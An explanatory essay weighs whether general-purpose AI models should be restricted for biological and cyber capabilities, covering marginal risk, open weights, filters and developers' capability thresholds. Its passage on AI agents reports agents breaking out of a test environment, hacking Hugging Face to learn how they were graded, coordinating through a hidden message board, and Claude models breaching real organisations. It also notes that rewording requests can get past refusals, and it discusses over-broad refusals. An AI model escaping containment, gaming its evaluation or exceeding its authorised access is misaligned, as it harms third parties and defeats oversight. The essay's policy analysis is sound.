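# Should General-Purpose AI Models Be Restricted for Their Dangerous Capabilities?

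## What it means to restrict a capability of a general AI model

A general-purpose AI model is a program that has learned from a large body of text, code, images or other data and can carry out many kinds of task, whereas most older software does one job. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Claude, from its rival Anthropic, run on such models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of users at almost a billion. A user can ask the same model for a letter to a landlord, a piece of software or a laboratory protocol. Some of what it can produce would also help someone break into a computer network or grow a dangerous virus.

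Some people regard general-purpose AI models as productivity tools, like word processors or spreadsheets, and attribute calls for limits to fear of the unknown. Others hold that the help attackers get from the models is reason enough to limit what the models will do. A third group takes a middle position and would give vetted users, such as a hospital's security team, more access than the public.

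### Why one model serves so many people

A general-purpose AI model learns its abilities from examples, whereas an engineer decides each function of a spreadsheet program. Developers start with a neural network, a large web of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. They run examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little whenever the network makes a mistake. As Bengio and colleagues explain, the network picks up patterns through this process without programmers writing them in. By the end, the weights hold whatever helped with the examples, including grammar, chemistry, and the conventions of a programming language.

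A general AI model has no separate hacking component that an engineer could delete, because harmful tasks can require the same skills as harmless ones. An office worker who wants to rename 4,000 files on a shared drive needs a script that goes through every folder and changes each file. Ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, does the same. Similarly, advice that helps a virologist work out why her cell cultures keep dying would help someone growing a pathogen just as well. Knowledge and tools that serve both harmless and harmful ends are called dual use. Anthropic, in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), calls cyber security "inherently dual use", because the skill a team uses to find and fix a flaw also lets an attacker find it.

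A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could contribute to mass harm if someone misused it. Removing one tends to remove useful abilities too. A developer could leave papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data, but the model would then be worse at virology for everyone, including vaccine researchers, and a user who already had such a paper could still paste it into a request and ask for an explanation. This approach probably suits biology better than cyber security, because knowledge of a particular pathogen is a narrow subject, whereas finding a flaw in software requires close reading of code, which is a large part of what programmers want from a model.

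In practice, companies mostly leave the capability in place and put barriers around it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes two Anthropic products that share one underlying model. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the public with strict safeguards on cyber security and biology, and offers Claude Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards, to organisations that apply and pass a check.

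### Uplift and marginal risk

The value of such barriers depends on how much the model adds to what an attacker could do without it.

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model than with the other means available, usually the internet. In a hypothetical trial, 200 people with no laboratory training attempt the same procedure. Half have only the internet, and 10 of those 100 succeed. The other 100 also have a model, and 15 succeed. The uplift is 5 percentage points, or a 50% increase in the success rate. The second figure sounds much worse, so it helps to know both. The result also depends on the comparison group. If the first group had worked without the internet, perhaps only 2 would have succeeded, and the 13-point difference would have included the benefit of the internet as well as that of the model.

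Marginal risk is how much a model or its release adds to the risk that would exist without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a six-step framework based on this idea. In an invented example, 20 groups a year try a certain kind of attack, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. On average, 0.2 attacks succeed a year, or one every five years. A new model raises the chance of success to 1.5 per cent, and the average rises to 0.3 a year. The marginal risk is 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one extra every ten years.

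If a rival model that anyone can download already gives those groups a 1.4 per cent chance of success, the new model adds only 0.02 attacks a year, or one every fifty years, even though it is exactly as capable as before. If there is no such rival, but the new model is so easy to use that 20 more groups decide to try, 40 groups with a 1.5 per cent chance each would carry out an average of 0.6 attacks a year. The marginal risk would then be 0.4 attacks a year, four times the original figure, even though each group's chance of success is still 1.5 per cent.

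A person can therefore consistently believe in a large uplift and a small marginal risk, or the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies of misuse had reached conflicting conclusions partly because they started from different assumptions about such things. Measuring the marginal risk of each model separately can also miss a cumulative increase. If ten developers in turn each release a model that adds 0.02 attacks a year to what the previous one made possible, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, even though the total doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 attacks a year.

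### Open-weight and closed models

How a model can be restricted depends largely on who holds its weights (its trained parameters), because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without permission. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, whereas users can reach a closed model only through a service that its developer or a partner runs.

With a closed model, every request passes through computers that the developer or its partner controls. The developer can read requests (within its privacy promises), block some of them, suspend an account, fix a weakness quickly or withdraw the model altogether. A developer that has published the weights can do almost none of this. Kapoor and colleagues point out that it cannot recall existing copies, stop users from sharing them or see how people use them. Users can also retrain the model until it no longer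 refuses anything. Some control remains when people rent the model from a hosting company, since the host knows which model it is running and could agree to watch for abuse.

In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma object to classifying models as simply "open" or "closed". A developer can publish the weights but keep the training data secret, or publish the code but keep its operating records private, and each choice affects safety and competition differently. They are right that lawmakers tend to overlook these differences. For misuse, though, the weights deserve most of the attention they get, because an attacker who has them needs little else from the developer.

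Control by the developer also creates problems for honest users. The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* reports that India's national cyber security agency, CERT-In, has received access to the model but has kept its trials small because the model runs on other people's servers and the agency does not want to send sensitive government data there. An open-weight model running on the agency's own machines would not raise that problem.

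### The forms a restriction can take

"Restricting AI" can mean anything from a line in the terms of service to a ban. The table lists the forms of restriction roughly from mildest to strictest.

| Form | How it works | Who is affected | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on use | A licence or contract forbids certain uses | People who obey contracts | Yes, the developer can rewrite the terms |
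| Trained refusals | Extra training makes the model decline certain requests | Every user of that version | Yes, with more training; for an open-weight model, outsiders can do this too |
| Filters | Separate software checks requests and answers and stops some | Users whose requests resemble harmful ones | Yes, quickly, and for one customer at a time |
| Identity checks | Users must show who they are and what work they do | People who cannot or will not show this | Yes, the developer can drop the check or revoke an approval |
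| Limited release | The developer picks the organisations that get the model | Everyone it did not pick | Yes, the developer can lengthen the list |
| Withheld weights | The developer never publishes the parameters | Researchers and firms that want to study, alter or privately run the model | Yes, but publication is final |
| Government order | A state forbids a release or attaches conditions to it | The developer and all its customers | Only by the state's own decision or a court's |

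The ranking is rough. Withholding a model's weights is low in the table, but someone who uses ChatGPT to write letters never notices it, while a poorly designed filter can frustrate the same person.

Rules on how a model may be used restrain the people least likely to misuse it. Kapoor and colleagues say such rules are hard to enforce on open models and easy for malicious users to ignore. They are somewhat more effective on a closed service, because they give the developer grounds to close an account.

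Day to day, developers restrict models mainly through refusals and filters, which sometimes let harmful requests through and sometimes block legitimate ones. Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps, which is why developers combine several safeguards. A model can also turn down a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one, which is called a false refusal. Anthropic's filters on Fable 5.2 are deliberately broad. Help Net Security reports that they block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weak points) and most biology research tasks. An older Claude model answers these requests instead, so a biologist gets a somewhat worse answer rather than none.

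Identity checks and limited releases both restrict who can use a model. Under an identity check, anyone who meets the published conditions may apply, and several companies now run vetting programmes this way. Under a limited release, the developer chooses the users. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview this way in April 2026, with no application form for firms it had not chosen. The model could find unknown software flaws and work out ways to exploit them. The Indian Express reports that the first partners included Microsoft, Google and Apple, and that the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries in June.

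Governments have restricted software before. Nobel and colleagues recall American efforts against strong encryption and tools for copying DVDs, each aimed at a narrow kind of code. They consider recent proposals different because these could rule out the open release of some advanced models entirely. Their main example is California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to monitor and safeguard their models after release, which nobody can do for copies on strangers' computers, so it could have prevented the release of open weights without explicitly forbidding it. Governments can also restrict models by direct order, as happened to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

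Publishing a model's weights is the only one of these steps that nobody can reverse, so a cautious developer has a reason to wait when it is unsure. That reason is limited, because a delay can also do harm that ending it won't undo. During a six-week delay, for example, a hospital's security team might miss the chance to use the model to find a flaw before a criminal does.

### Danger, effect and fairness

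Arguments about these measures often conflate three questions: whether the danger is real, whether a given limit reduces it, and whether the limit is fair. Each calls for different evidence. Uplift trials and records of actual attacks help show whether the danger is real. Whether a limit works depends on how easily attackers can get around it and what else they could use. Experiments cannot settle whether a limit is fair, but facts about whom it burdens can help.

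How much a restriction burdens legitimate users, how dangerous the capability is, and whether the restriction works are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Axios, in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), reported that the leading models often refuse requests from many people who defend computer networks. That burden matters when judging whether a restriction is fair, but it does not show how much an attacker would have gained from the same answers. Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the research available then could not establish the marginal risk of open models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Their conclusion concerns models that are now several generations old, and it does not show that the danger is small. Evidence that a model gives dangerous help also does not establish that a filter on that model would stop anyone.

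"Fair" itself has at least three meanings in this debate.

A restriction should treat like cases alike. Two biologists with the same training and the same question should get the same answer, whether they work at a famous university or a small company. The comparison with word processors relies on this principle. If a model adds no more danger than software that nobody restricts, a special rule for models is arbitrary. A rule that binds a closed model but exempts an equally capable open one also violates the principle.

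Restricting a capability can also mean keeping the burden on users in proportion to the harm prevented. Help Net Security reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than the previous version, with a drop of about 60 per cent in cyber security and 40 per cent in biology. Anthropic says that the safeguards are as robust as before. If that is right, a large share of the earlier blocks burdened users without protecting anyone. This is hard to judge from outside because only Anthropic has the data to check it.

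The remaining meaning is procedural. Whoever imposes a limit should publish the rule, give reasons, hear appeals and answer to someone. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers of closed models decide on their own what counts as acceptable behaviour. A company may fail to meet this standard even if it decides wisely, and following every procedural step does not prevent a government from imposing a limit far out of proportion to the harm.

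These meanings conflict. A filter that blocks every user treats them equally, but it also restricts a hospital's security staff because of what a few criminals might do. Graded access, which gives vetted users more of a model's capability, reduces that burden, but someone has to judge the applicants, and the fairness of the system depends on how well they do it.

### Late 2026

At the end of November 2026, most of the strictest limits on the leading American models are ones their developers have adopted voluntarily. In September OpenAI announced that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of its flagship GPT-6 Astra (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to selected vetted customers. It plans to extend access within weeks to every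 customer it has approved for advanced security testing (NDTV, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*). Anthropic went further on 30 November. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that it delayed the public release of its newest model by six weeks and limited its own employees' use of it, partly because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough and partly because the model might take unauthorised actions. The delay may be extended in January. Some insiders doubt that waiting will be enough. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that staff at both companies consider some unreleased models too dangerous to release.

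## The case for treating AI models as ordinary tools

Opponents of restrictions often compare AI models to software that nobody restricts. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who runs the company Answer.AI, made this comparison in a submission to the drafters of SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor later vetoed. *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024) describes an AI model as general-purpose software, "much like a word processor, calculator, or web browser". Howard argued that a model's developer, like a browser's, cannot guarantee that nobody will ever use the product for fraud. If the law held developers liable for such misuse, he argued, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could afford to make these tools. He wanted lawmakers to regulate the use of AI in fields such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, rather than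 the development of models.

Howard had given fuller reasons the year before, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). When someone emails a blackmail threat, the law punishes the blackmailer, not the computer's manufacturer. A trained model, Howard wrote, is a mathematical function that takes in numbers and returns numbers, and it has no effect until somebody connects it to a system that acts. He concluded that developing a model could not be harmful in itself.

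Howard also thought that restriction could make matters worse. The only sure way to stop people from misusing a general-purpose model is to keep it from them and offer a narrow, supervised service instead. The companies running the service would still have the full model, and so would anyone who bribed an employee or stole the weights. He feared that a few companies and thieves would hold the most powerful technology while everyone else had a weaker version. If AI did turn out to be dangerous, he preferred to protect the places where the damage would happen, such as benchtop DNA printers. If these machines could produce a dangerous pathogen, securing them all would be a big job, but a much smaller one than controlling the world's computers.

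In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), he summarized this as advice to regulate systems rather than models. A hospital's diagnostic program is a system, and the model inside it is one component. He later added that the drafters of SB 1047 had also originally meant to regulate systems, but that an error in the definitions made the bill apply to models instead.

Ryan Khurana, who worked for a company that makes AI image products, had made a similar argument in a commentary for the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank. A member of Congress had asked White House officials to restrict access to open models like Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, after people used it to make degrading pornography. Khurana replied that Stable Diffusion's developer had not made it for that purpose, just as Adobe had not made Photoshop for it, and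 that the law should punish offenders after they misuse such tools. He made one exception, for tools whose makers intend them to enable harm.

### What "normal" means

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, developed this position furthest in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. (Kapoor also led the 2024 work on marginal risk.) By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that it will change the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Even electricity and the internet count as normal in this sense. They contrast this view with treating AI as something like a separate species.

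The word "normal" misled some readers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title. They also restated the claim behind most of their advice about misuse: AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it, so society has many opportunities to step in.

Critics have mostly attacked the forecast. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, beginning with the thesis that advanced AI will spread slowly. The speed of adoption matters less for misuse, because a criminal can start using AI immediately even if a bank may need years to reorganise its work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. Their policy advice may also be right even if AI is not a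 normal technology. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, rejects the comparison with past technologies but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct, since slowing defenders down is especially unwise if AI is abnormal.

### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of misuse is phishing, in which a fraudster sends a message that tricks someone into giving away a password or opening a malicious link. The attacker might ask a model to pick out personal details from an employee's social media profiles, then to write a friendly email that mentions the employee's hobby. A marketing department could make the same requests. Only the attacker's plan makes them part of a crime, and the model has no access to that plan. A model that refuses to write persuasive emails therefore turns away marketers as well as fraudsters, and one that writes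 them all helps both.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the main defences at the points an attack has to get through. For phishing, that means filters that scan incoming mail, browsers that block malicious websites, and staff who have learned to be suspicious. For biological weapons, they would concentrate on the stages where someone has to order and obtain materials. They still see some use in training models to refuse, because refusals slow down casual offenders.

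Phishing suits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument unusually well because every request involved is commonplace. By contrast, few people have a legitimate reason to ask for a working attack on a particular make of insulin pump. Blocking that request would burden far fewer people than blocking persuasive emails, but they would include the engineers who protect insulin pumps, and a filter could not identify them from the request alone. Narayanan and Kapoor consider giving models much more information about their users, but object that this would put private data at risk and break the security rule that a program should have access only to what it needs. An identity check requires far less data. Their argument is strong against relying on the model to judge a request, but weaker when the developer knows who its customers are.

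### Resilience and restriction

Nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy, means keeping powerful AI in few hands, for instance through licences, export controls or a ban on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever the source. They doubt that nonproliferation can last, because many organisations publish their training methods, the cost of building a given model keeps falling, and criminals ignore licences. A government would therefore need ever harsher measures to keep the same capability scarce.

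They also think nonproliferation would create single points of failure. If thousands of products run on the same model, one weakness exposes them all, much as the worms of the 2000s spread through computers that all ran Windows. A country that relies on the secrecy of a few companies' weights could lose its main defence in a single theft. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from political philosophy that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

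Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) replies to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unforeseen dangers justify extraordinary regulation. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harm that no one has yet demonstrated, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. None of these features rules a measure out, but each means it needs a stronger justification.

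Narayanan and Kapoor cite several precedents. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aid a crime. The federal government opened a criminal investigation against a programmer for releasing encryption software, yet encryption now protects online banking. Fuzzers, programs that bombard software with malformed input to make it fail, have for years found flaws on a scale that no person could match. Anyone can download them, and they became mainly a tool of defence. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the transition still did damage, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They also note that Americans accepted a large expansion of federal surveillance after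 the arrival of dynamite. Encryption and fuzzers turned out to favour defenders, but people could be sure of that only afterwards, and the hard decisions about a new capability have to be made without that knowledge.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the cyber models of 2026 to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk, and they accept that limiting access might help in the short run. Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes. Narayanan and Kapoor call such efforts important but insufficient. They estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so limiting access delays the spread of these capabilities by roughly that long.

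Even a delay of a few months can help defenders. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that defence will probably win eventually, but perhaps only after a few years of constant hacks, because owners are slow to patch cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems. A few months would be only a small part of that period, but the delay would come at the start, when defenders have patched the fewest systems.

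It is also unclear whether anyone will pay for resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government's record on it is poor. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company by order. They may well be right that a country with strong defences would have little need to limit models, but where those defences have not been built, a limit on access may be the only measure that can be ready in time.

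### Permission by default

Ben Brooks applies this position to open-weight models in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He argues that governments should permit powerful open models unless they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. To decide what is unacceptable, officials should weigh proven risks against benefits, considering how likely and severe the harm would be and how certain the estimates are. Brooks would let governments restrict software designed for unlawful misuse or with no other plausible application. If necessary, he would also have leading developers obtain outside tests before release and share the findings with government institutes.

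Under this rule, evidence can justify a restriction. Brooks wrote in August 2025, before Mythos, that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Someone could accept his rule today and conclude that it permits limits on some cyber capabilities. The rule also leaves open who bears the lower cost. Patching a hospital's equipment may cost society less than withholding a model, but the hospital pays for the patching and never agreed to the release. It is also unclear whether the cheaper measure has to exist already. If a government could screen orders for synthetic DNA but has not done so, the danger remains even though it could be avoided.

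Taken together, these writers' arguments come to roughly this:

1. The abilities that make a general-purpose model dangerous also make it useful, and most people use them harmlessly.
2. Whether a use is harmful often depends on facts that neither the model nor its developer knows.
3. Limits on the model therefore block many honest users and still miss determined attackers.
4. Attackers can get similar help from other tools, or soon will from models that they can download.
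5. To do serious harm, an attacker must still overcome obstacles in the world, such as a well-defended network or a supplier that checks its customers, and society can strengthen those obstacles.
6. Governments should restrict a general-purpose tool only if the risk is unacceptable and no less costly measure would reduce it enough.

Proponents conclude that the law should punish harmful uses, society should strengthen the obstacles to harm, and models should stay generally available. This conclusion also depends on the assumption that strengthening the obstacles is less burdensome than limiting the models and happens soon enough.

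The rule about when governments may restrict a tool is a judgement about the burden of proof, so no experiment will settle it. The other premises are mostly factual, and they can hold for one capability but not another. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so there are several points at which they can be stopped. A cyberattack can be carried out from a computer without buying any materials, and most of the obstacles to it are the defences of the victim, which may be a school with one overworked technician.

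### Working through the marginal risk

A model's marginal risk depends on whether attackers could get similar help elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues apply their six steps to automated vulnerability detection, which uses software to search other software for security flaws.

The analyst first identifies the threat and who poses it, in this case lone hackers, small groups or states that use an open-weight model to look for flaws. The analyst then describes the risk that exists without such models. Attackers already had fuzzers and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins, and they need only one usable flaw, whereas defenders have to worry about all of them. Third, the analyst considers existing defences, which include running the same tools on an organisation's own software, paying outsiders to report flaws, and layering protections so that one flaw does not expose the whole system.

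The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with open models. They noted that a closed model would not necessarily be safer, since its developer would struggle to tell a criminal's search for flaws from a defender's. The fifth step is to estimate how easily defenders could respond to any added risk. Researchers had already used language models to expand the coverage of a popular fuzzer, and defenders have better access to their own systems than intruders do. The final step is to state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. On that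 basis, they judged the marginal risk to be low.

Those assumptions are now the most useful part of the analysis, because they show where to look when models improve. By September 2026 Kapoor himself, writing with Narayanan, thought it plausible that AI agents would upset the balance, so repeating the six steps today could lead to a different verdict. One of the conditions under which restrictions seemed unnecessary was that defenders had better tools than attackers. In April 2026 some defenders did have better tools than most attackers, but partly because Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, which is awkward for opponents of limits. If the company had sold the model to everyone on the first day, criminals could have bought it too.

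The framework gives a different answer for fake sexual images of real people. People had long made these with Photoshop, the software in Khurana's comparison, but it took practice and time, which probably put many people off. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from open image models, because someone can adapt a model to one person's likeness and users without any skill can then produce the pictures, in some cases on a phone.

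Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left their analysis of the marginal risk incomplete. None of the six could by itself show an increase in risk, though the gaps do not make the studies wrong. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, and that it covers only dangers somebody has already thought of.

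### How far the comparison with office software holds

Models are most like office software in how much of their use is harmless. Howard wrote that most people are not "Bad Guys", and few of his opponents would disagree. But the share of harmless users is a poor measure of danger. Suppose that a billion people use a product and that one in ten million of them would like to cause mass harm. Whether the product is a word processor or a model, 99.99999 per cent of its users are harmless, and the risk depends on how much it helps the other 100.

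A word processor can format an attacker's plan, but the attacker has to know what to put in it. A model can explain a technique, find the mistake in a failed attempt and suggest what to try next. The internet and fuzzers make better comparisons, and Narayanan and Kapoor use both. They argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about biological weapons is already widely available online. However, a web page cannot answer a follow-up question. *Taking the Myth Out of Claude Mythos*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security, plays down the idea that Mythos introduces a new class of vulnerability. It says the real change is in speed, persistence and consistency, which people find very hard to match by hand. Even on this account, the model supplies many hours of skilled work, which no word processor does. How much that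 helps an attacker has to be measured and cannot be inferred from a comparison with office software.

Howard is right that no maker can foresee every misuse, and developers may not foresee what a model will be able to do. According to ISACA, Anthropic did not train Mythos to attack systems, and its skill came with improvements in understanding code, reasoning and working independently. But a developer can test a model before selling it, and Anthropic knew what Mythos could do in time to restrict its release. A developer that runs a closed model can also watch for misuse as requests arrive, whereas the maker of a word processor installed on a user's laptop normally doesn't know what the user types. Developers cannot ensure that a model is *never* used for harm, as Howard says, but they could still have a duty to prevent the misuse they can reasonably detect.

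The comparison with word processors is stronger when it comes to removing dangerous abilities. A word processor that could not produce a threatening letter would be a poor word processor, and a model's dangerous abilities are just as hard to remove without losing useful ones. But the developer of a closed model can at least give different users different access, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Makers of word processors have had no reason to do this.

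### When the tool acts

Howard's claim that models "don't do anything themselves" reasonably described the chatbots of 2023. Since then, developers have connected models to software that lets them run code, use the internet and work towards a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. A model set up this way is called an AI agent.

*OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) describes how agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their controlled environment in July 2026. The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well models can break into computer systems, and the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not yet released (Hindustan Times, *‘Primarily a PR story’*). Once the agents had internet access, hundreds of them hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how the test was being graded. According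 to *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026), the attack involved more than 1,200 agents. They had begun to cooperate through a hidden message board, and roughly 700 went on to attack the company's servers.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed breaches of its own, of a kind no spreadsheet has caused. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests that the company had configured wrongly.

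Those who see models as tools reply that the companies failed to contain their own experiments. Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, argues in its *Agents Find a Way* (2026) that OpenAI took a model trained to be unusually persistent, ran it without cyber safeguards and asked it to exploit something, so it exploited weaknesses in the environment meant to contain it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Hindustan Times that the episode was mainly a public relations story that OpenAI was promoting to make its technology look powerful. Olson objects that portraying the agents as conspirators with feelings distracts from the people in charge. She writes that OpenAI had spotted warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that known methods of controlling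 agents would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do.

The reply is right about limits on customers. OpenAI itself was running the ExploitGym test, so stricter filters on its public products, an identity check or a shorter list of approved buyers would have made no difference. Howard's principle that responsibility lies with the user even makes sense here, because OpenAI was both the user and the maker.

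His claim that developing a model cannot be harmful is harder to defend, because one of the models was unreleased and the damage still reached another company. Kapoor and Narayanan now concede that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, including cyber security. They still think that society should identify specific dangers and build defences against each. They expect extra spending to achieve more if it goes to controlling agents than to training them to behave well, but they do not regard control as a solved problem and warn that more capable agents will require better methods.

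The reply also leaves out what happens when customers run such agents themselves. A security firm that tests a client's network with an unfiltered agent needs the kind of containment that OpenAI got wrong, and it will usually have fewer specialists to build it. Limits on access would not have stopped the July attack, but they do affect how many organisations could repeat it. A developer or a government could require such firms to run these agents only inside a tested enclosure. Such a rule would govern use, as Howard recommends, but nobody has needed one for an ordinary tool like a word processor.

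## The case for limits on biological and cyber capabilities

People who want to limit dangerous capabilities can accept that almost everyone uses AI models harmlessly. Their argument is about a very small group of users, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Few people have both the skill to cause mass harm and the wish to do so. Most virologists have no desire to start an epidemic, and most people who would like to start one would not know how.
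2. A model that supplies the missing skill turns some of the people with the wish into capable attackers, even if nobody becomes more malicious.
3. Their attacks mostly harm people who never used the model and never agreed to the risk.
4. Punishment comes too late. An attacker may be dead or out of reach, and could not compensate thousands of victims anyway.
5. A limit on the capability can therefore be worth its cost even if nearly all the people it affects are harmless, provided that it prevents enough harm.

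The fourth step is a reply to Howard, who wanted the law to punish the blackmailer and leave the computer's manufacturer alone. Punishing only the user works fairly well for blackmail, because most blackmailers fear prison and each can hurt only a few people, but it works badly against someone willing to die in an attack.

Bengio and colleagues support the second step, explaining that models can gather information from across the internet, interpret it and tailor advice to a particular plan. This lowers the expertise an attacker needs, so more people can cause harm.

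*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A lone attacker still has to do the laboratory work, whereas an organised group can pool its members' skills and equipment. Insiders can get around the checks meant to stop outsiders. States may gain least in relative terms because they already employ experts, but even a small improvement to a large weapons programme could matter a great deal.

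The argument is somewhat different for cyber security, where there are already many skilled attackers. Ransomware gangs lack time more than knowledge, because breaking into a well-run network can take days of expert work. A model that does this work lets newcomers carry out such attacks and lets existing gangs attack many more victims.

### A tiny share of a billion users

Suppose, as before, that a billion people use a model and that 100 of them want to cause mass harm. One of them could do it without the model, and five could do it with the model's help. Each capable person has a 2 per cent chance of carrying out a successful attack in a given year, and each successful attack kills 10,000 people. On average, there would be one attack every 50 years without the model and one every ten years with it. Average deaths would rise from 200 a year to 1,000.

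Suppose that a filter prevents half of the 800 extra deaths but turns away a million legitimate requests a year. That comes to 2,500 false refusals for each life saved. Most people would probably accept this if a typical refusal wasted a few minutes of someone's time, but fewer would if many of the refusals delayed medical research.

The least certain figure is the number of people who would attempt a massacre. Developers can count their users, and experiments can give some idea of how much a model helps, but surveys won't identify the people who are planning an attack. The model adds 8 deaths a year if one user in a billion would try, and 8,000 if one in a million would.

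History narrows the range a little. With a thousand would-be attackers and the other figures unchanged, an attack that killed 10,000 people would happen every five years even without AI, and nothing like that has happened. Such attacks may be rare because hardly anyone wants to commit them, in which case a model changes little. Or they may be rare because the people who want to commit them lack the skill, which a model could supply. The case for limits depends on the second explanation being at least partly true.

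### How developers turn the argument into rules

Developers have written rules that link a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

The rules cover only a few kinds of danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for a capability if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the capability to the harm, and tests must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and people must not have been able to cause it in the same way with older tools, such as those of 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example, ordinary phishing, would probably not be severe enough to fall under these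 rules.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the developer undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Use filters, exempt trusted users from them, keep searching for ways around them, and protect the weights from theft |
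| Anthropic CB-2 | Replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon, with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detecting such threats |
| OpenAI High, biology | Give people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Secure the model, and have safeguards against misuse in place before release |
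| OpenAI Critical, biology | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making a dangerous agent without human help when connected to equipment | Halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | As for biology, with added safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour when OpenAI uses it widely inside the company |
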